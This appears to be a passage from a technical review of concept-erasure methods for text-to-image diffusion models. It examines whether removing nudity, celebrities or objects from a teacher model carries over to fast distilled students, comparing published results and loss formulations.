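All of these methods leave the original model intact. Ziv and Sharif also consider attackers who have the full weights. To recover the erased concept from an edited model, such attackers have to search for prompts or retrain, but with VESFlow or DVE they only have to run the standard sampling code. Sampling-time erasure therefore gives no protection once the weights are public, but it suits companies that run the model on their own servers, where users can't change the sampler.

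## Whether erasure passes from teacher to student

A developer who also controls the distillation can remove a concept before the fast student exists, either by erasing it from the teacher or by adding a forgetting term to the distillation loss. If the student already exists, the developer can train an erasure adapter on the teacher and load it on the student. This matters because, according to the reviewers who accepted Ziv and Sharif's paper, companies increasingly ship fast checkpoints as drop-in replacements for slow ones and assume that the teacher's safety properties carry over.

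| Route | Teacher's weights | New distillation run | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the teacher, then distil | needed | whenever the list of concepts changes | usual, not essential |
| Forget during distillation | needed | whenever the list of concepts changes | usual, not essential |
| Load the teacher's erasure adapter on the student | needed to train the adapter | none | essential |
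| Erase the finished student | not needed | none | – |

Distillation takes most of the compute. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite 32 hours on one A100 GPU to distill a latent consistency model and 36 hours on 72 A100s, or about 2,600 GPU-hours, for DMD2. Their own method, which erases concepts from a student that has already been distilled, takes about 15 minutes on one smaller GPU.

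### The direct comparison on Flux

Ziv and Sharif compared three of these routes with EraseAnything, which they chose because its adapter can move between models. The routes were erasing nudity from the finished Flux SCFM, erasing it from Flux dev before distilling, and loading Flux dev's erasure adapter onto the ordinary Flux SCFM.

No method made the student as safe as the erased Flux dev, where NudeNet flags 8.2% of images. Loading the teacher's adapter came closest, so its rate lies between 8.2% and 16.3%, the rate after erasing the student directly. The SD3.5 Turbo experiments covered only direct erasure and adapter transfer, because repeating the adversarial distillation would have taken too much compute. If transfer also outperformed direct erasure there, it left between 14.8% and 29.9% of images flagged.

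The result for erasing the teacher first is surprising. Flux SCFM is itself an adapter on Flux dev, so two of the routes produce models of the same form. Write $\theta$ for Flux dev's weights, $\Delta_e$ for the erasure adapter and $\Delta_s$ for the adapter that speeds the model up:

$$\theta_{\text{transfer}} = \theta + \Delta_e + \Delta_s, \qquad \theta_{\text{erase first}} = \theta + \Delta_e + \Delta_s'$$

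The only difference is that $\Delta_s$ was distilled from the original Flux dev and $\Delta_s'$ from the erased one. The student with $\Delta_s'$ was less safe, even though its teacher no longer generated nudity. Apparently the distillation run undid part of the erasure.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one erasure method, one concept and the lightest kind of distillation. Ziv and Sharif don't report how much the results vary between training runs, and they have no result for erasing a teacher before adversarial distillation, which changes a model much more than SCFM does.

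The ranking also depends on the use of EraseAnything, which works poorly when trained on a student. A well-tuned ESD, applied directly to Flux SCFM, leaves 8.4% of images flagged, and DICE leaves 5.3%, which is lower than any EraseAnything route. So a developer who has the teacher may still do better by erasing the concept from the student with a method designed for students.

### A second comparison, on Stable Diffusion students

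Patel and colleagues report that erasing a concept from a finished student works about as well as erasing it from the base model and distilling again. Their method, CePU, uses pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and a version of the same scene edited to be safe. It adds noise to each image at two neighbouring noise levels and compares the clean images that the student predicts from them. A student trained for consistency should predict nearly the same image both times. Using the unsafe prompt for both images, CePU trains the student to be more consistent on the safe image and less consistent on the unsafe one, relative to a frozen copy of the student.

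This doesn't contradict Ziv and Sharif, because CePU, unlike EraseAnything, was designed for few-step models. But Patel and colleagues worked with noise-predicting students, so their finding may not hold for Flux or SD3.5.

Their experiments also show that ESD and UCE have been tested on latent consistency models in published work. The table gives NudeNet's total detections over six sets of risky or adversarial prompts. DreamShaper LCM is a latent consistency version of a popular Stable Diffusion variant, and SD-Turbo is an adversarially distilled student. Both ran for four steps.

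| Method | DreamShaper LCM | SD-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,120 | 876 |
| ESD-x | 941 | 683 |
| ESD-u | 648 | 33 |
| UCE | 922 | 533 |
| CePU | 130 | 6 |

ESD-u badly damaged SD-Turbo, even though its erasure there looks excellent. On harmless prompts, the perceptual distance between images made before and after erasure (LPIPS, where 0 means identical) was 0.48 for ESD-u and 0.08 for CePU. On DreamShaper LCM, both methods removed Angelina Jolie completely, but recognition of other celebrities fell from 68% to 2% with ESD-u and only to 55% with CePU.

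### Whether the distillation data contain the concept

A distillation loss is an average over training prompts. If $p(c)$ is the share of prompt $c$ in the data, a velocity-matching loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c p(c)\;\mathbb{E}_z\,\big\|v_\theta(z,c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(z,c)\big\|_2^2$$

where $v_{\text{teacher}}$ is whatever target the method builds from the teacher. If the data include prompts for nudity, the erased teacher's response to them becomes a target and the student learns it. If they don't, the loss places no direct constraint on how the student responds to "nudity". That response then depends on the student's starting weights and on the side effects of training on everything else.

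Ziv and Sharif's distillation was probably close to the second case, since they had filtered explicit photographs (less than a tenth of the collection) out of the training data, and few of the remaining captions are likely to mention nudity. This filter is sensible when distilling an ordinary model, but with an erased teacher it removes most of the examples on which the teacher differs from the original model.

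Side effects of further training alone may be enough to bring an erased concept back. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) fine-tuned erased models and found that golf balls, erased with ESD-u, returned after training on only 50 images, but Van Gogh's style, erased with ESD-x, did not. The paper attributes this to ESD-u editing the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates, while ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers. SCFM's adapter covers every attention and feed-forward layer, so by this reasoning it could disturb almost any erasure.

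Few-step students usually start as copies of their teachers, so they also copy any concept that the teacher suppresses but still contains. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a paper on language models, avoids this by training a student with random starting weights on the unlearned teacher's outputs, using data that include the forgotten subject. This student can't inherit traces of the subject through its starting weights, but distilling it takes as many updates as the original pretraining. That would be impractical for most developers working with a model the size of Flux.

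Distillation can also remove unwanted traits. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that consistency distillation reduced how much memorisation of training images a student inherited, even when the teacher was strongly overfitted. A student therefore may not inherit all of its teacher's flaws or safeguards.

The effect of adding concept prompts should depend on the distillation method. SCFM takes its targets from the teacher's velocities, so a nude photograph in the data wouldn't directly train the student to draw nudity. LADD compares the student's images with images the teacher generated, and an erased teacher would generate mostly safe ones. ADD's discriminator compares the student's images with real photographs. If those include nudity, the discriminator would reward the student for drawing it, which would counteract the signal from the erased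 teacher. A developer using ADD would therefore need to add concept prompts without matching photographs.

These are predictions, and the one for SCFM would take fairly little compute to test. A developer could erase nudity from Flux dev and distil the erased model twice, once on the filtered data and once on the same data with prompts for nudity added. If missing prompts caused the loss of erasure, the second student should match the erased teacher much more closely than the first.

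### Distilling erased experts into one adapter

*FlowErase-OPD* does include concept prompts, and the erasure passes almost completely to the student. The method starts with twelve experts, each a copy of Flux schnell from which FlowErase-RL has erased one concept: nudity, Van Gogh's style or one of ten kinds of object. It then trains a single adapter on the original schnell to imitate all twelve.

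In each training run, the student generates an image from a prompt that names one of the concepts. At every latent $z$ along the way, the loss compares where the student's next step would land with where the matching expert's step would land. An Euler step of length $\Delta$ lands at $z - \Delta v$, so the loss reduces to matching velocities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,\big\|v_\theta(z,c_k) - v_k(z,c_k)\big\|_2^2$$

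Here $c_k$ is the concept prompt and $v_k$ is the velocity that its expert predicts. Because the latents are on-policy, training covers the student's own mistakes. For example, if the student starts generating a nude figure, the target is the expert's prediction at that intermediate latent.

To protect other images, some batches use ordinary captions and the unedited schnell as the teacher. The training code adjusts the share of these batches between 15% and 30% and gives more training to the concepts that remain furthest from their experts.

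| Measure | Original schnell | Single-concept experts | Student, twelve concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet detections on I2P | 602 | 53 | 66 |
| Nudity detections left, average of seven prompt sets | 100% | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Recognition of erased objects, relative to before | 100% | 0.77% | 0.62% |
| FID (average over the ten experts for objects) | 43.6 | 46.1 | 42.1 |

The student erases about as well as its experts and changes ordinary images less than the object experts do on average. It also does much better than FlowErase-RL trained on all the concepts at once, which left 168 detections on I2P. The student is slightly better than the expert on some objects and slightly worse on others. Churches were recognised 0.8% as often as before with the student, against 4.2% with the church expert, while the figures for parachutes were 1.2% with the student and 0.2% with the expert.

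A smaller experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD-trained experts. NudeNet detected 621 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 357 after ESD and 356 after distillation. By this count, the student removed almost exactly as much nudity as ESD did, and both left more than half of it.

Adding the ordinary captions, with the unedited schnell as their teacher, weakened the erasure of nudity. The student kept 11.3% of the original nudity detections on I2P without the captions and 32.6% with them. The captions describe many people, so training the student to draw people as schnell does seems to have pulled nudity back towards its original level. Adjusting the balance during training lowered the figure to 11.0%. For objects, adding the captions made little difference (4.6% without them, 5.3% with them).

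An erased teacher that also handles the ordinary captions wouldn't pull the student back towards the original model in this way. But the experiment shows that the mix of prompts can strongly affect what a student learns about a concept, even when the mix includes concept prompts.

The main limitation is that the experts and the student all take 12 steps. *FlowErase-OPD* therefore shows that distillation can transfer erasure from one set of weights to another, but not that erasure persists when the student takes fewer steps than the experts. The method also needs a separate reinforcement-learning run for every expert, which takes a lot of compute.

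Erasure seems to hold as more concepts are erased, with nudity at 11.8% of its original level for three concepts, 12.1% for five and 11.0% for twelve. *FlowErase-OPD* lists Flux dev as the model for this test, but its twelve-concept row is identical to the schnell results, so it is unclear which model produced the other two rows.

### Forgetting while the student learns

*Score Forgetting Distillation* (SFD; Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) combines distillation and forgetting in one objective. It trains a one-step student to imitate the teacher on most prompts. For prompts about the concept to be forgotten, the student learns to generate what the teacher would generate for a harmless prompt.

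Suppose the student turns noise and a prompt $c_2$ into an image $x$, and the training code adds noise to $x$ to get $z$. If the student's noised images for $c_2$ had the same distribution as the teacher's for $c_1$, their scores would be equal everywhere. So the method minimises the average squared difference between the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}(c_1,c_2) = \mathbb{E}_{z\,\mid\,c_2}\Big[w\,\big\|s^*(z,c_1) - s_\theta(z,c_2)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

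Here $s^*$ is the frozen teacher's score, $s_\theta$ is the score of the student's noised images and $w$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. This one formula gives both losses:

- With the same prompt on both sides, a prompt $c_r$ to keep, it is the distillation loss $\mathcal{L}(c_r,c_r)$.
- With a forgotten prompt $c_f$ for the student and a replacement $c_o$ for the teacher, it is the forgetting loss $\mathcal{L}(c_o,c_f)$.

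For example, the student's images for "brad pitt" have to match the teacher's distribution for "a middle aged man". Training minimises $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(c_r,c_r) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}(c_o,c_f)$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the two terms.

The teacher supplies $s^*$, but nobody knows $s_\theta$ in advance. As in DMD2, an auxiliary network estimates it by learning to recover $x$ from $z$. With a squared-error loss, its best prediction $\hat x_\psi$ is the average of the student images that could have produced $z$. In the notation of noise-predicting models, the score follows from that average:

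$$s_\theta(z,c) = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\hat x_\psi(z,c) - z}{1-\bar\alpha}$$

The teacher's score has the same relation to its own estimate, $\hat x^*$. Subtracting one score from the other cancels $z$, which leaves a comparison of two clean images:

$$\mathcal{L}(c_1,c_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w\,\bar\alpha}{(1-\bar\alpha)^2}\,\big\|\hat x^*(z,c_1) - \hat x_\psi(z,c_2)\big\|_2^2\right]$$

In practice this form trains poorly, because the auxiliary network always lags behind the student and the gradient ignores how the network depends on it. There is an equivalent form. Since $\hat x_\psi$ is the average of $x$ given $z$, replacing it with $x$ in one of the two factors doesn't change the expected value:

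$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat x^* - \hat x_\psi\big\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big(\hat x^* - \hat x_\psi\big)^\top\big(\hat x^* - x\big)$$

Chen and colleagues use a loss equal to the right-hand side minus $\alpha$ times the squared difference, with $\alpha$ usually 1 or 1.2. Training alternates between updating the auxiliary network and updating the student. It needs no real images or long sampling runs from the teacher.

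The clearest results are on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The method replaced aeroplanes with cars. Forgetting accuracy is the share of images generated for the forgotten class that a classifier no longer assigns to it, and FID is calculated on the nine other classes. SalUn is an erasure method that edits only the weights most relevant to the forgotten class.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Forgetting accuracy | FID | Passes per image |
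|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 98.5% | 7.94 | 1,000 |
| ESD | 91.21% | 12.68 | 2,000 |
| SalUn | 99.96% | 11.25 | 2,000 |
| SFD | 99.64% | 5.35 | 1 |

The one-step student almost completely stopped generating the erased class, and it made better images of the other classes than the slow models did. On STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images, forgetting accuracy was 99.02%.

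Chen and colleagues also tried distilling first and forgetting afterwards. After distillation, the forgetting stage took about 1,500 steps to reach 99.5% forgetting accuracy and an FID of 5.73. With enough training, distilling and forgetting at the same time gave slightly better results on both measures. The two-stage version suits a developer whose list of concepts to erase keeps changing, since each change needs only a short second stage.

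The main results on Stable Diffusion come from this two-stage version, so they are evidence about erasing concepts from a student with the teacher's help. A detector recognised Brad Pitt in 2.5% of the erased student's faces, down from 60.6% for the original model, and Angelina Jolie in 1.1%, down from 73.8%. ESD-x did about as well, at 2.0% and 3.4%, but it did not make the model faster.

For nudity, the table gives the probability of an inappropriate image on I2P prompts.

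| Model | Inappropriate images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 28.5% | 31.9 |
| One-step student, ordinary distillation | 26.9% | 31.2 |
| One-step student, distilled with a negative prompt | 21.0% | 31.2 |
| ESD-u | 16.9% | 30.2 |
| One-step student, two-stage forgetting | 11.0% | 30.3 |

Distillation itself suppressed nudity only in the student trained with a negative prompt. Its training replaced the null prompt in the guidance formula with a list of nudity keywords, so the student learned guidance that pointed away from nudity. This lowered the nudity rate by about a fifth compared with ordinary distillation, without lowering the CLIP score. It is an easy precaution for a developer who already plans to distil a model, but it is much weaker than the two-stage method.

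Chen and colleagues did not test any flow-matching models. Their losses compare estimates of the clean image, which can be computed from a flow-matching model's output as $z - \sigma v$. The same objective should therefore work with a different weighting of noise levels.

### Loading the teacher's adapter on the student

Part of the evidence for adapter transfer comes from Gandikota and Bau, who trained attribute and style adapters on SDXL and loaded them on four of its students. The table gives the percentage change in CLIP similarity that each adapter caused on each model.

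| Model | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |

Every adapter worked on every student, at 71% to 170% of its strength on SDXL. Gandikota and Bau conclude that distillation preserves a model's representations of concepts. They also transferred adapters from students to the base model.

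This result seems to conflict with the rotated concept direction that Ziv and Sharif measured in adversarially distilled students, possibly because the two experiments measure different things. The concept direction depends on the model's outputs, including its null-prompt prediction. Loading an adapter changes weights inside the network and doesn't involve the null prompt. A student that started as a copy of its teacher may still use similar internal features for "smile" or "nude", even if it turns them into different velocities. The experiments also used different models, and nobody has measured the rotation in SDXL's students or tested these attribute adapters on SD3.5 Turbo.

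Adding an attribute is also easier than removing one. If an adapter makes a face smile and also changes the background, the CLIP similarity still rises. At 71% strength, a smile adapter still produces a visible smile, but an erasure adapter might leave some of the concept. If the student's concept direction is the same as the teacher's, an adapter trained to match the null-prompt prediction would leave $0.29\delta$ at that strength. One trained with ESD at $\eta = 1$ has more margin because its full shift is $-2\delta$. It would leave $-0.42\delta$, which still points away from the concept.

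None of Gandikota and Bau's adapters erases anything. The evidence on erasure comes from Ziv and Sharif's comparison and from Choi and Yoon's tests with a MeanFlow student, in which a transferred ESD edit was about 30% less effective than on the teacher. Erasure evidently transfers too, but loses some effectiveness.

A difference in guidance may explain part of that loss on Flux. EraseAnything normally trains on Flux dev at guidance 3.5, while Ziv and Sharif sample Flux SCFM at 5. If the adapter applies a fixed shift of $-7\delta^*$, it takes Flux dev from $+3.5\delta^*$ to $-3.5\delta^*$ but Flux SCFM only from $+5\delta^*$ to $-2\delta^*$. The student would then steer away from nudity less strongly even if distillation had changed nothing else. Training the adapter at guidance 5 before moving it to the student would remove this mismatch.

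A developer can also multiply a transferred adapter by a constant, as people do with sliders for age or smiling. If the erasure is too weak on the student, multiplying by 1.3 or 1.5 might restore it, although this would also increase any damage to other images. Ziv and Sharif don't report trying this.

### Acceleration adapters on erased models

Some speed-ups, including SCFM's, come as separate adapters. A user can add one to an erased base model and get a fast model that the base model's developer never tested.

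Ziv and Sharif's transfer experiment on Flux covers this case, although they don't present it that way. Adapters add to the weights, so loading the erasure adapter on Flux SCFM gives the same model as loading the SCFM adapter on an erased Flux dev. Their result therefore means that speeding up an erased Flux dev brings back some nudity, but leaves less than EraseAnything does when trained on the fast model.

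The same argument applies to Choi and Yoon's transferred ESD edit if one treats the difference between the MeanFlow student and FLUX.1-lite as the speed-up.

There don't appear to be published tests of the popular acceleration adapters for SDXL or Stable Diffusion on erased models. These tests would be easy to run because the adapters don't need retraining. A developer who publishes an erased base model could load the adapters and repeat the safety tests with four sampling steps and with one.
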